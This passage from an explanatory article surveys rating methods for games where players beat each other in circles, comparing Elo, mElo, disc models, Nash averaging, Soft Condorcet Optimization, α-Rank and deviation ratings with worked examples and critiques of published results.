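For a transitive disc, it is always possible to choose the numbers so that every $v$ is positive. The log-odds can then be written as

$$L_{ij} = v_i v_j \left(\frac{u_i}{v_i} - \frac{u_j}{v_j}\right)$$

Bertrand and colleagues interpret $u/v$ as a player's strength and $v$ as the player's consistency. The stronger player is always the favourite, and a more consistent player more reliably beats weaker opponents and loses to stronger ones.

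This solves the earlier problem in which player 1 beats both opponents 55% of the time and player 2 beats player 3 95% of the time. Elo puts player 2 first. The disc model can describe the game exactly with these numbers:

| Player | Strength | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.083 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.427 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.213 |

Player 1 is the strongest but has very low consistency, which keeps both of player 1's matchups close. For players 2 and 3, the log-odds are 2.427 × 1.213 × (1 − 0) = 2.94, which gives the stronger of the two a 95% chance of winning.

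The strengths don't measure how far apart the players are. With three players, any strengths in the same order, such as 100, 1 and 0, fit equally well if the consistencies change to match.

The disc model also has an online update. It changes strength in proportion to $\delta$, as in Elo, but multiplies the step by both players' consistencies. Both players' consistencies rise when the stronger player wins and fall when the weaker player wins.

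### Predicting hidden matchups

Bertrand and colleagues tried these models on the mixtures of an additive and a cyclic game described earlier. The table gives the typical errors on the hidden win rates, in percentage points:

| Share of the additive game | Elo | One disc | Two discs | mElo, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 75% | 10 | 10 | 3 | 10 |
| 50% | 19 | 18 | 5 | 19 |
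| 25% | 25 | 11 | 2 | 12 |
| 0% | 28 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 7 |

One disc, which uses two numbers per player, predicts both the purely transitive game and the purely cyclic game almost perfectly. It barely beats Elo on an even mixture of the two, because a single disc has to be either fully transitive or fully cyclic. Two discs predict the mixture much better but need four numbers per player.

The figures for mElo are hard to believe. Each mixture consists of rating differences plus one rotation term, so the mElo formula can represent all five games exactly. The errors must come from how the model was fitted or from a reporting mistake. A reporting mistake is quite possible, because the published mElo figures are identical to those for a different method in the same table.

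Bertrand and colleagues also tested the models on win rates between computer strategies in many other games. On average, the disc model predicted hidden matchups better than mElo, with fewer numbers per player. The improvement over Elo was greatest in strongly cyclic games such as Blotto and Kuhn poker, a very simple form of poker. When the win rates were random, extra numbers made the predictions worse because there was no pattern to learn. Extra numbers also did not improve the predictions for Connect Four or a small version of the board game Quoridor, and Bertrand and colleagues could not explain why.

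### Many solutions and no single valley

Vectors are harder to learn than ratings because the log loss is no longer convex. In the softened rock-paper-scissors, reversing all three arrows changes the sign of every $u$ and $v$ but leaves the products in the rotation term the same. The original and reversed arrows therefore both give perfect forecasts, with a log loss of 0.562. Halfway between them, all the arrows have length zero and every forecast is 50%. The loss there is 0.693, but a convex function can't be higher at the midpoint than at both ends.

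Rotating all the vectors by the same angle also leaves every forecast unchanged. *A Practical Guide to the Multi-Dimensional Elo Rating System* (2026) points out that two people could fit mElo to the same games and get different vectors without either making a mistake. A single player's vector therefore has little meaning on its own, and the right way to compare two fits is by their forecasts.

Elo can give all new players the same rating, but mElo vectors need to start with different values. If every vector starts at zero, none will ever change, because each update to a player's vector is a multiple of the opponent's vector. If all players start with the same non-zero vector, the model can never represent more than it could with a single pair of numbers, however many pairs each vector has. The guide recommends random starting vectors.

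### Feedback loops in the original updates

The same multiplication can cause feedback loops. When two players' arrows are short, the updates are small and the arrows can shrink towards zero. Long arrows get large updates, so one surprising result can overshoot the best values and make the arrows longer still.

The guide shows the shrinking with two players whose vectors are $(x, 0)$ and $(0, x)$. Their log-odds are $x^2$, so the model needs an $x$ of about 0.64 to represent a 60% favourite. When $x$ is small, the forecast is close to 50%. With a step size of 0.9, a win for the favourite then multiplies $x$ by about 1.45, while a loss multiplies it by about 0.55. After ten games with six wins and four losses, $x$ has changed by a factor of

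$$1.45^6 \times 0.55^4 = 0.85$$

In the long run $x$ shrinks to zero and the forecast approaches 50%, although the favourite keeps winning 60% of the games.

With a step of 0.9, this happens to any favourite who wins less than about 62% of the time. With a step of 0.1, the threshold is only 51%, so small steps mostly avoid the problem. The sample code from Balduzzi and colleagues uses a step of 1 for the vectors, so its threshold is 63%. The two-player example is somewhat artificial because it leaves out mElo's ordinary ratings, which could account for a 60% advantage on their own. But they cannot do so when the advantage is part of a cycle.

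The guide fixes this by dividing each vector step by the combined length of the two arrows, $\sqrt{|c_i|^2 + |c_j|^2}$, where $|c_i|$ is the length of player $i$'s arrow. This prevents short arrows from causing tiny steps and long arrows from causing huge ones. In a simulation of three players who each tended to beat the next in a circle, with the favourite winning 80% of the time, the corrected version came close to the true win rates after about 1000 games and then fluctuated around them, as Elo ratings do around their resting point.

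The guide suggests that these feedback loops largely explain why mElo has done poorly against Elo in practice. That is possible, but its simulations involve only two or three players, so they can't show how much the repair would help on real data. Another reason, from the comparison on sparse data described earlier, is that players often have too few games to estimate the extra numbers.

### Which games the vectors need

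Who plays whom matters as well as the number of games. In the earlier example with only Paper–Rock and Rock–Scissors games, Elo fits both pairings but gives a wrong forecast for Paper against Scissors. A model with two-number vectors can also fit both pairings exactly while giving Paper any probability of beating Scissors, so its forecast for that game depends on the random starting vectors.

For models that use only vectors, the guide gives a condition under which the results determine every forecast. With one pair of numbers per player, there must be three players who have each beaten both of the others at least once. It must then be possible to add the remaining players one at a time, each with enough results against players already included. One win and one loss against a single opponent place a newcomer on the Elo scale, but here they fix only one of the newcomer's two numbers, so the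 newcomer needs results against at least two opponents whose vectors point in different directions.

With two pairs of numbers, the condition requires a starting group of five players who have all played each other, and with three pairs it requires seven. The condition is sufficient, but nobody knows whether it is necessary.

### Learned counter categories

Sorting players into types can reduce the number of quantities to learn. Lin and Wu give each player an Elo rating and a category, and keep one shared table of how much each category gains or loses against every other. In the softened rock-paper-scissors, all three ratings would be equal, and the table would raise Paper's forecast against Rock from 50% to 75%.

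The algorithm learns the categories from results. After each game, it updates the ratings as in Elo and calculates the surprise, which is the result minus Elo's forecast. It draws a category for each player from that player's current probabilities and moves the table entry for those two categories slightly towards the surprise. It also records each player's average surprise against every category, finds the row of the table that best matches this record, and raises the player's probability of belonging to that row's category.

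Lin and Wu tested the method on 1.3 million games between the 45 civilisations in the strategy game Age of Empires II, and on 10.2 million games between 91 types of Hearthstone deck. The table shows how often each system correctly identified the stronger side of a pairing in games left out of the fitting:

| System | Age of Empires II | Hearthstone |
|---|---|---|
| Elo, K = 16 | 52.4% | 74.9% |
| Elo, K = 0.1 | 64.7% | 81.3% |
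| mElo, K = 16 | 51.0% | 61.1% |
| 3 categories | 66.5% | 81.5% |
| 9 categories | 68.7% | 85.7% |
| 27 categories | 71.3% | 90.9% |
| 81 categories | 75.0% | 94.4% |

With 81 categories, the method clearly beats Elo in both games. But Age of Empires II has only 45 civilisations, so each could have its own category. The table would then be as detailed as a list of win rates for every pairing, and the data contain more than 1000 games per pairing to learn it from. With three categories, a real simplification, the method only slightly outperforms the better version of Elo.

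The method also fits some chance results in the Age of Empires II data. With 81 categories, it identified the stronger side in 94.3% of pairings in the games used for fitting and 75.0% in the games not used for fitting.

mElo's poor results are partly due to its settings. Lin and Wu used K = 16, which is also a bad choice for Elo in these data. When both systems use that K, they perform almost equally well in Age of Empires II, but Elo still performs much better in Hearthstone.

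The test counts only whether a system picks the right side, so it doesn't show whether the percentages are accurate. The method adds the table entry directly to Elo's probability, so the total can exceed 100%. For example, a 91% favourite with a 25-point matchup advantage would get 116%.

### A model that assumes few cycles

Okahara and colleagues allow any cyclic pattern but assume that most cyclic effects are small. They estimate both parts of the Hodge decomposition from the results, using 36 adjustable numbers for the cyclic part when there are ten players.

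The method is Bayesian, so it combines the results with a prior assumption about which values are plausible and produces a range for each quantity instead of a single estimate. The prior pulls small cyclic effects strongly towards zero but leaves large ones mostly alone. If the results show no sign of cycles, the model reduces nearly to ordinary Bradley–Terry, so a user doesn't have to decide in advance how many numbers each player needs.

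Okahara and colleagues tested the new model on simulated games among ten players, with cyclic effects ranging from none to many. The ordinary Bradley–Terry model did well when there were almost no cycles, but its errors grew quickly as cycles became more common. The new model's errors stayed much lower in cyclic games. It also estimated the ratings more accurately than an earlier Bayesian model that allowed cycles.

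A later set of simulations, with 20 games per pair, measured how well each model judged its own uncertainty. Ideally, 95% of the models' 95% intervals would contain the true log-odds:

| Model | Intervals containing the true log-odds | Average running time |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 36% | 0.9 seconds |
| Earlier Bayesian model with cycles | 67% | 639 seconds |
| New model | 93% | 1.3 seconds |

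Bradley–Terry's intervals are far too narrow because they account for luck in the results but not for cycles. However, the comparison favours the new model because the simulated games came from an extended version of it. Running time would also increase quickly with more players, because the number of cyclic effects grows roughly with the square of the number of players.

The extended version can use known facts about each pair of players. Okahara and colleagues applied it to 10,693 fights among ten canaries, recorded in 1936 and 1937. Males usually dominated females, but females tended to dominate their own mates during the breeding season. In one cycle, a female dominated her mate, he dominated another male, and that male dominated her. The cyclic part accounted for about 43% of the total squared log-odds.

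Sex and mating explained about 82% of the rating part but only 34% of the cyclic part. The data combine nine months of fights, so some of the cycles may come from changes between seasons. For example, if a female dominated her mate only in spring, the combined record could show a cycle that never existed at any one time.

### Forecasts without a ranking

Even perfect forecasts do not determine how to rank the players. In the softened rock-paper-scissors, mElo predicts every pairing correctly, but its predictions give no basis for putting any player first. For the three Go programs, its forecasts reproduce the cycle in their results.

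Ranking players by the rating in mElo is risky because the vectors can also encode overall strength. If every player has $v = 1$, the rotation term is $u_i - u_j$, so $u$ could hold all the differences in strength while the ratings were equal. *A Practical Guide to the Multi-Dimensional Elo Rating System* notes that nothing in the original updates prevents this overlap. Two fits with identical forecasts could therefore rank the players differently.

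Calculating each player's average log-odds from the forecasts removes this ambiguity, but these averages, like Elo ratings, can still change when someone adds a copy of a player. A matchmaker who only wants close games can use the forecasts directly, but anyone who wants a ranking still has to decide how much a win against each opponent should count.

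## How can players be ranked when they beat each other in a circle?

When Paper beats Rock, Scissors beats Paper and Rock beats Scissors, every order of the three contradicts at least one result. Ranking players in such a circle therefore requires an additional rule for how much each result counts.

Elo ranks players by their average result against the opponents they happened to meet. Adding a second, identical Scissors to the softened rock-paper-scissors therefore puts Rock first. Rock wins 58% of its games, each Scissors wins 50%, and Paper wins 42%.

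### Scoring players against an unbeatable mix

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed Nash averaging, which rates each player against a calculated mix of opponents instead of the actual field. The mix comes from a game in which two people each choose a mix of players, such as half Rock and half Paper. A referee draws one player at random from each mix. The first person's payoff is the log-odds that their player wins, and the second person's payoff is minus that amount. A mix is unbeatable if no other mix has a positive average payoff against it. A pair of such mixes is called a Nash equilibrium, and each player's Nash average is their average log-odds against the unbeatable mix.

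In the softened rock-paper-scissors, Paper beats a mix of half Rock, a quarter Paper and a quarter Scissors on average. Its average log-odds against that mix are 0.5 × 1.10 − 0.25 × 1.10 = 0.27, so the other person would choose Paper. Only a mix of equal thirds can't be beaten this way. All three players have average log-odds of 0 against it, so they tie.

When the second Scissors joins, the weights become 1/3 for Rock, 1/3 for Paper and 1/6 for each Scissors. Rock's score is then

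$$\tfrac13(-1.10) + \tfrac16(1.10) + \tfrac16(1.10) = 0$$

and the other three also score 0. The two Scissors share the weight that one had before, so the copy changes nothing. Any other split of that third, such as 1/4 and 1/12, would also be unbeatable and give the same scores. Balduzzi and colleagues always take the most even unbeatable mix, which makes the answer unique.

Weak players don't distort the result either. Novice, who loses to the other three players 90% of the time, gets no weight and scores −2.20, which is 382 Elo points below the others. Adding fifty more copies of Novice would leave every score the same.

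Three players in a circle also tie when the circle is lopsided. Each player's weight is proportional to the favourite's log-odds in the game between the other two. In the earlier example, where Paper beats Rock 90% of the time and the other two favourites win 60%, Scissors gets 73% of the weight because it is the only player favoured against Paper. Rock and Paper get about 13% each. All three score 0, whereas Elo puts Paper 144 points above Rock.

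If one player is the favourite against everybody, Nash averaging gives that player all the weight. In the game where player 1 beats both opponents 55% of the time and player 2 beats player 3 95% of the time, this corrects Elo's mistake by ranking player 1 first. But players 2 and 3 tie, 35 points behind, because the method counts only their results against player 1 and ignores their matchup with each other, which is the most one-sided in the game.

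### What Nash averaging costs

The unbeatable mix can change abruptly after a small change in the results, as Balduzzi and colleagues show with a family of three-player games. Suppose A beats B 82% of the time, B beats C 82%, and C beats A 50.5%. The three form a circle, so their scores tie. If C's win rate against A drops to 49.5%, a change of two results in 200 games, A is favoured against both other players and gets all the weight in the mix. B's score then falls by about 260 Elo points, although none of B's results changed.

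An unbeatable mix is still stable in a weaker sense, because it becomes at worst slightly beatable when the win rates change slightly. This is reassuring for someone choosing a team, but it doesn't help B.

Balduzzi and colleagues also caution that the method takes control away from users, who may have good reasons to disagree with the weights, and that it is only as good as the collection of players it starts from. They call Nash "a harsh master" because the method assumes the toughest possible opposition.

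Balduzzi and colleagues' Atari example shows how much that assumption matters. They took published scores for 20 agents, including a human baseline, on 54 video games. One imaginary player chose agents, and the other chose the games on which those agents did worst. The human tied for first place with the best programs of the time. Balduzzi and colleagues concluded that the programs had seemed superior because the collection of games suited them. That may be right, but an opponent choosing this way will concentrate on the few games where programs struggle, so the result is weak evidence of how they perform on a typical game.

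### Putting the player who beats everyone first

Voting theory studied circles long before game-playing programs existed, because majorities can prefer candidates in a circle too. A Condorcet winner is a candidate who would win a head-to-head vote against every other candidate. In a game, it is a player who is the favourite against every opponent. The softened rock-paper-scissors has no Condorcet winner, but many other games do, and it is natural to require that a ranking put such a player first.

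Elo doesn't always give the highest rating to the Condorcet winner, the candidate who beats every other one head to head. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents*, give an example with five votes. Two voters rank the candidates A, B, C, and three rank them C, A, B. C is the Condorcet winner because it beats both A and B by three votes to two. But A beats B by five votes to zero, which gives A seven pairwise wins to C's six. An Elo fit rates A about 53 points above C and predicts that A would win 58% of comparisons with C, although A won 40%.

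Soft Condorcet Optimization tries to find the order that disagrees with as few of the comparisons as possible. Counting disagreements directly gives a function that jumps whenever two players swap places, which gradient descent can't handle. The method therefore uses a smooth substitute. If $\theta$ denotes a rating, each comparison adds the loss

$$\sigma(\theta_{\text{loser}} - \theta_{\text{winner}}), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

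which is close to 0 when the winner has a much higher rating and close to 1 when the loser does. Elo's log loss has no upper limit, so it goes to great lengths to avoid a confident mistake. Here no single comparison can cost more than 1.

The guarantee for Condorcet winners follows in a few lines. Suppose $c$ beat $b$ in $N_{cb}$ comparisons and lost $N_{bc}$. Since $\sigma(x) + \sigma(-x) = 1$, their total loss is

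$$N_{cb}\,\sigma(\theta_b - \theta_c) + N_{bc}\,\sigma(\theta_c - \theta_b) = N_{bc} + (N_{cb} - N_{bc})\,\sigma(\theta_b - \theta_c)$$

If $c$ is a Condorcet winner, $N_{cb} - N_{bc}$ is positive for every opponent $b$, so raising $c$'s rating $\theta_c$ always lowers the loss. The best ratings therefore put $c$ at the top of the permitted range, such as 100 on a scale from 0 to 100, and no other player can be rated higher.

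In the softened rock-paper-scissors, the principle can't choose between Scissors–Paper–Rock, Paper–Rock–Scissors and Rock–Scissors–Paper, because each order gets two favourites right and one wrong. Adding a second Scissors breaks the tie. Rock–Scissors–Paper still gets only one pairing wrong, Paper against Rock, while the other two orders now get two wrong. Copies can therefore decide the order inside a circle, and here they produce the same order as Elo. They can't move a Condorcet winner who beats the copied player out of first place.

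The guarantee applies to the best possible ratings, which are hard to find because the loss isn't convex. Lanctot and colleagues tested ordinary gradient descent on 12,680 sets of rankings from elections, sports and other sources. With up to 500 candidates, it ranked the Condorcet winner first, when there was one, in 92% to 100% of cases, depending on the number of candidates. With more than 500, it did so in only 56%. For the 865 sets with ten candidates or fewer, they could also calculate the order with the fewest disagreements, and gradient descent ordered at most 4.3% of pairs differently on average.

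The method also did well with sparse data. In simulated four-player contests among 20 players of known skill, it came closest to the true order when at least 59% of pairs had never met. Elo was about as accurate when the pairings were random, but less accurate when players mostly met opponents of similar skill.

The largest test used 31,049 games of Diplomacy, a seven-player strategy game, among 52,958 people. Each game has 21 pairs of players, and Lanctot and colleagues counted how many pairs finished in the opposite order to the ranking. On games not used for fitting, the average was 8.34 pairs per game for Elo and 8.10 for Soft Condorcet Optimization, so Elo ordered about 60% of pairs correctly and Soft Condorcet Optimization about 61%. The 8.10 figure somewhat overstates the advantage because it is the lowest point on a curve that rose again with further training. A variant with a different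 loss reached 8.05, but it follows win rates, as Elo does, and doesn't guarantee first place to a Condorcet winner.

Unlike Elo ratings, these ratings determine only an order. A gap of 20 points has no fixed meaning as a winning chance.

### Survival in a population

Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2019) based their ranking method, α-Rank, on evolution. In the simplest version, everyone in a population plays the same strategy until one individual randomly switches to another. The new strategy either dies out or spreads to the whole population, and it is more likely to spread if it beats the current one. As this process repeats, α-Rank orders the strategies by the share of time the population spends on each over the long run. *Ranking Joint Policies in Dynamic Games using Evolutionary Dynamics* describes a large share as a sign that a strategy resists invasion by others.

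The parameter α controls how strongly evolution favours the better strategy. When α is very large, a strategy takes over if it is favoured against the current one and fails otherwise, so only the direction of each matchup matters. In the softened rock-paper-scissors, the population moves from Rock to Paper to Scissors and back to Rock, spending a third of its time on each. It never returns to Novice, so Novice's share is zero.

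Copies do change these shares. With two Scissors in the game, two players can successfully invade a population of Paper players instead of one, so it lasts half as long as a population of Rock players. The shares become 40% for Rock, 20% for Paper and 20% for each Scissors, which puts Rock first, as it is under Elo.

Omidshafiei and colleagues designed the method for games with many players or with payoffs that don't sum to zero, where a Nash equilibrium can be extremely hard to compute. They applied it to poker programs, simulated football players, and versions of AlphaGo and AlphaZero. Because the method follows how a population changes, it can represent a group of strategies that replace one another indefinitely.

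Its weakness is sensitivity to noise. If only the favourite in each matchup counts, and not the margin, a few lucky results in a close matchup can reverse an arrow and redirect the whole process. Rowland and colleagues proved that the number of games needed to get every arrow right grows with the inverse square of the smallest margin, so halving that margin requires four times as many games. With a moderate α, they needed around 1000 games per matchup to get reasonably accurate shares for ten simulated football players, which is more than most pairs of human players ever play.

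### Comparisons with a third side

Nash averaging requires two sides with exactly opposed interests. A comparison of two language models also depends on the prompt, since one model may be better at coding and the other at summarising. Several researchers at Google DeepMind therefore treat the comparison as a three-player game in which two players choose models and the third chooses the prompt or task.

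With a third player, a rating method may have to choose between several equilibria. For example, everyone driving on the left is an equilibrium, and so is everyone driving on the right. Marris, Lanctot and colleagues (2022), in *Game Theoretic Rating in N-player general-sum games with Equilibria*, make the choice easier by using coarse correlated equilibria. In this kind of equilibrium, a coordinator draws a combination of choices from a publicly known distribution, and no player could do better on average by ignoring the coordinator and always making one fixed choice. Marris and colleagues rate each choice by its average payoff when the coordinator assigns it.

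For a two-player contest, this method agrees with Nash averaging, except that it uses win probabilities instead of log-odds, so it also works when one player is certain to win. In one of the paper's examples, Rock always beats Scissors, Paper beats Rock 80% of the time and Scissors beats Paper 70% of the time. If a game against oneself counts as half a win, the average results are 57% for Rock, 53% for Paper and 40% for Scissors. The equilibrium mix is 20% Rock, 50% Paper and 30% Scissors, and each of the three wins half its games against this mix.

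Marris and colleagues also rated the 20 football clubs of the 2018/19 English Premier League. Manchester City, Chelsea, Leicester and Crystal Palace formed a weak circle and tied for the top rating, although Leicester and Crystal Palace had finished in the middle of the table. Marris and colleagues consider this grouping a strength, but that is hard to accept here because each pair of clubs met only twice, so one lucky goal could create or break the circle.

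With three players, ratings of this kind can change when someone adds a copy of a choice. *Deviation Ratings*, by Marris and colleagues, solves this problem. It rates a choice by how much a player's average payoff would change if they always made that choice instead of following the coordinator. In equilibrium nobody can gain this way, so the highest possible rating is 0. The algorithm finds the equilibrium in which the largest of these changes is as low as possible, fixes the ratings of the choices that reach that limit, and repeats this for the rest. A copy only repeats an existing condition, so it can't change any rating.

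One test of deviation ratings used August 2024 results from LiveBench, a collection of 18 tasks for language models. One player chose the task and earned more when the two models' scores differed more. Elo and plain averages gave almost identical ratings. Under deviation ratings, four models tied for first: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each was strong on a different task, such as code generation for Claude and summarising for Gemini. A model that at least matched every other model on every task would have come first, alone or tied.

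Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) tested whether copied prompts change rankings in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*. They compared 17 models on 500 prompts, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge. At first, their equilibrium rankings were close to Elo's, with a few models moving by one or two places. They then added copies of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro had done badly. With 250 copies, Gemini 1.5 Pro fell well down the Elo ranking. It stayed first in the equilibrium rankings even with 500 copies, though in one version it tied with two other models.

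Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may have favoured its own answers, so the experiment is poor evidence about which model was best. It is better evidence about how copies affect the rankings, because the judge was the same throughout. The guarantee covers only exact copies, but near-copies changed the rankings gradually.

Liu and colleagues also simulated developers aiming for a high rating. Each new model was the candidate with the highest rating. Under Elo, the models increasingly specialised in whichever skill the initial prompts tested most, whereas equilibrium ratings led them to improve across a wider range of skills.

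The main disagreement is over whether repeated prompts should count. Ignoring a thousand copies of a prompt helps if one person submitted them to promote a model, but it discards evidence of what users want if they came from a thousand people with the same problem. Liu and colleagues recognise that ignoring repetition conflicts with voting, where two people who agree are supposed to count twice. Their alternative is also biased, because it gives most weight to prompts that separate the strongest models, which may not be the prompts that matter to users.

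### One number without additivity

Vadori and Savani keep a single number per player, but their ordinal potential-based rating requires only that the player with the higher number be the favourite. The gap between two numbers doesn't have to determine the winning chance through one fixed curve, so A's chance against B and B's chance against C no longer determine A's chance against C. They show that if no pairing is exactly even, such numbers exist precisely when the game is transitive.

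They also prove that Elo itself can find a correct order after a suitable change to the data. First, write each win rate $p$ as a margin $x = 2p - 1$, which runs from −1 to 1. Then replace the margin by

$$\frac{\tanh(\beta x)}{\beta}$$

where tanh is an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1. A large β makes narrow and wide margins almost equal but never changes who the favourite is. Take the game with win rates of 55%, 55% and 95%, where Elo wrongly puts player 2 first. With β = 10, the three rates become 53.8%, 53.8% and 55%. Player 1's total score is now 1.08 and player 2's is 1.01, so Elo puts them in the right order.

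If β is large enough, this works for every transitive game in which no pairing is exactly even. All the favourites then win by nearly the same margin, so a player's total depends mainly on how many opponents they beat. But a 51% favourite also counts almost as much as a 95% one, and with few games per pair, many of the narrow favourites only appear to be favourites because of luck.

When players beat each other in a circle, no set of ratings can put every winner above the player it beats, so Vadori and Savani give everyone in the circle the same rating. They illustrate this with 20 versions of the StarCraft program AlphaStar. The top seven versions each had their own rating, the next twelve shared one because they belonged to a large circle, and the last version lost to all the others. These ratings identify favourites accurately, but they don't rank the twelve tied versions, more than half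 the field, against each other.

Vadori and Savani report that a neural network based on these ideas identified favourites better than Elo in nine games. For AlphaStar, for example, the network identified 95% of them and Elo 86%. But the network also learned three pairs of extra numbers per player, much as mElo does, and Vadori and Savani switched the single rating off in most of the games, so these figures don't show how well one number per player can work.

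The methods give these results for the softened rock-paper-scissors:

| Method | One Scissors | Two Scissors |
|---|---|---|
| Average results or Elo | All equal | Rock, then Scissors, then Paper |
| Nash averaging or deviation ratings | All equal | All equal |
| Fewest wrong favourites | Three orders equally good | Rock, then Scissors, then Paper |
| α-Rank with a large α | All equal | Rock first, the others equal |
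| Ordinal potential-based rating | All equal | All equal |

### The case for plain averages

A player's average result changes little when only a few games change. In the example where changing two results in 200 lowered B's rating by about 260 points under Nash averaging, B's average result stays at 50%, A's rises from 65.75% to 66.25%, and C's falls from 34.25% to 33.75%. Before the change, Nash averaging rated A and C equal, although A won nearly twice as large a share of its games as C did.

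Averages are also easy to explain. A player can check an average by adding up the results, whereas checking an equilibrium takes a linear program and some trust. Elo keeps much of this simplicity and, as Lanctot and colleagues acknowledge, can forecast games and update ratings after each one.

The strongest argument against plain averages is that they depend on the field of opponents. Marris and colleagues object in *Deviation Ratings* that anyone can make Rock, Paper or Scissors come first by changing the population. If most of the population plays Paper, for instance, averages rank Scissors first. But Scissors does win the most games in that population, and someone who has to play in it should want to know this.

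They reply, as before, that opponents adapt and avoid vulnerable moves. This is convincing for strategies that people can switch, such as decks in a card game, but much less so for a chess federation or a football league, whose members can't turn into one another. Crystal Palace will face the other 19 clubs next season (relegation aside) whatever the equilibrium mix is, and its average result against them decides its place in the table.

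Equal weights are reasonable even when the field of opponents is unknown, because they make the fewest assumptions about whom a player will meet, as Marris and colleagues noted in 2022. Some evidence also suggests that averages are good enough for the kind of contest Elo was built for. *Deviation Ratings* describes an experiment that repeatedly replaced the worst-rated quarter of a small population of game strategies with random new ones. In a game where one side's gain was the other's loss, both plain averages and deviation ratings brought the population closer to equilibrium. In a game with more mixed interests, only deviation ratings did.

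When the recorded players aren't the right field to average over, a weighted average may be enough. If two Scissors players are identical and the organiser counts each as half a player, every player's average result returns to 50%. Anyone can see the weights and dispute them, but to set them, the organiser has to know which players are effectively the same.

The 2022 method also has a tolerance setting that lets users choose a point between an equal spread over opponents and a full equilibrium. In the Premier League data, Leicester, Crystal Palace and Newcastle climbed the ranking as the setting moved towards equilibrium, so users have to decide how high these teams should rank.
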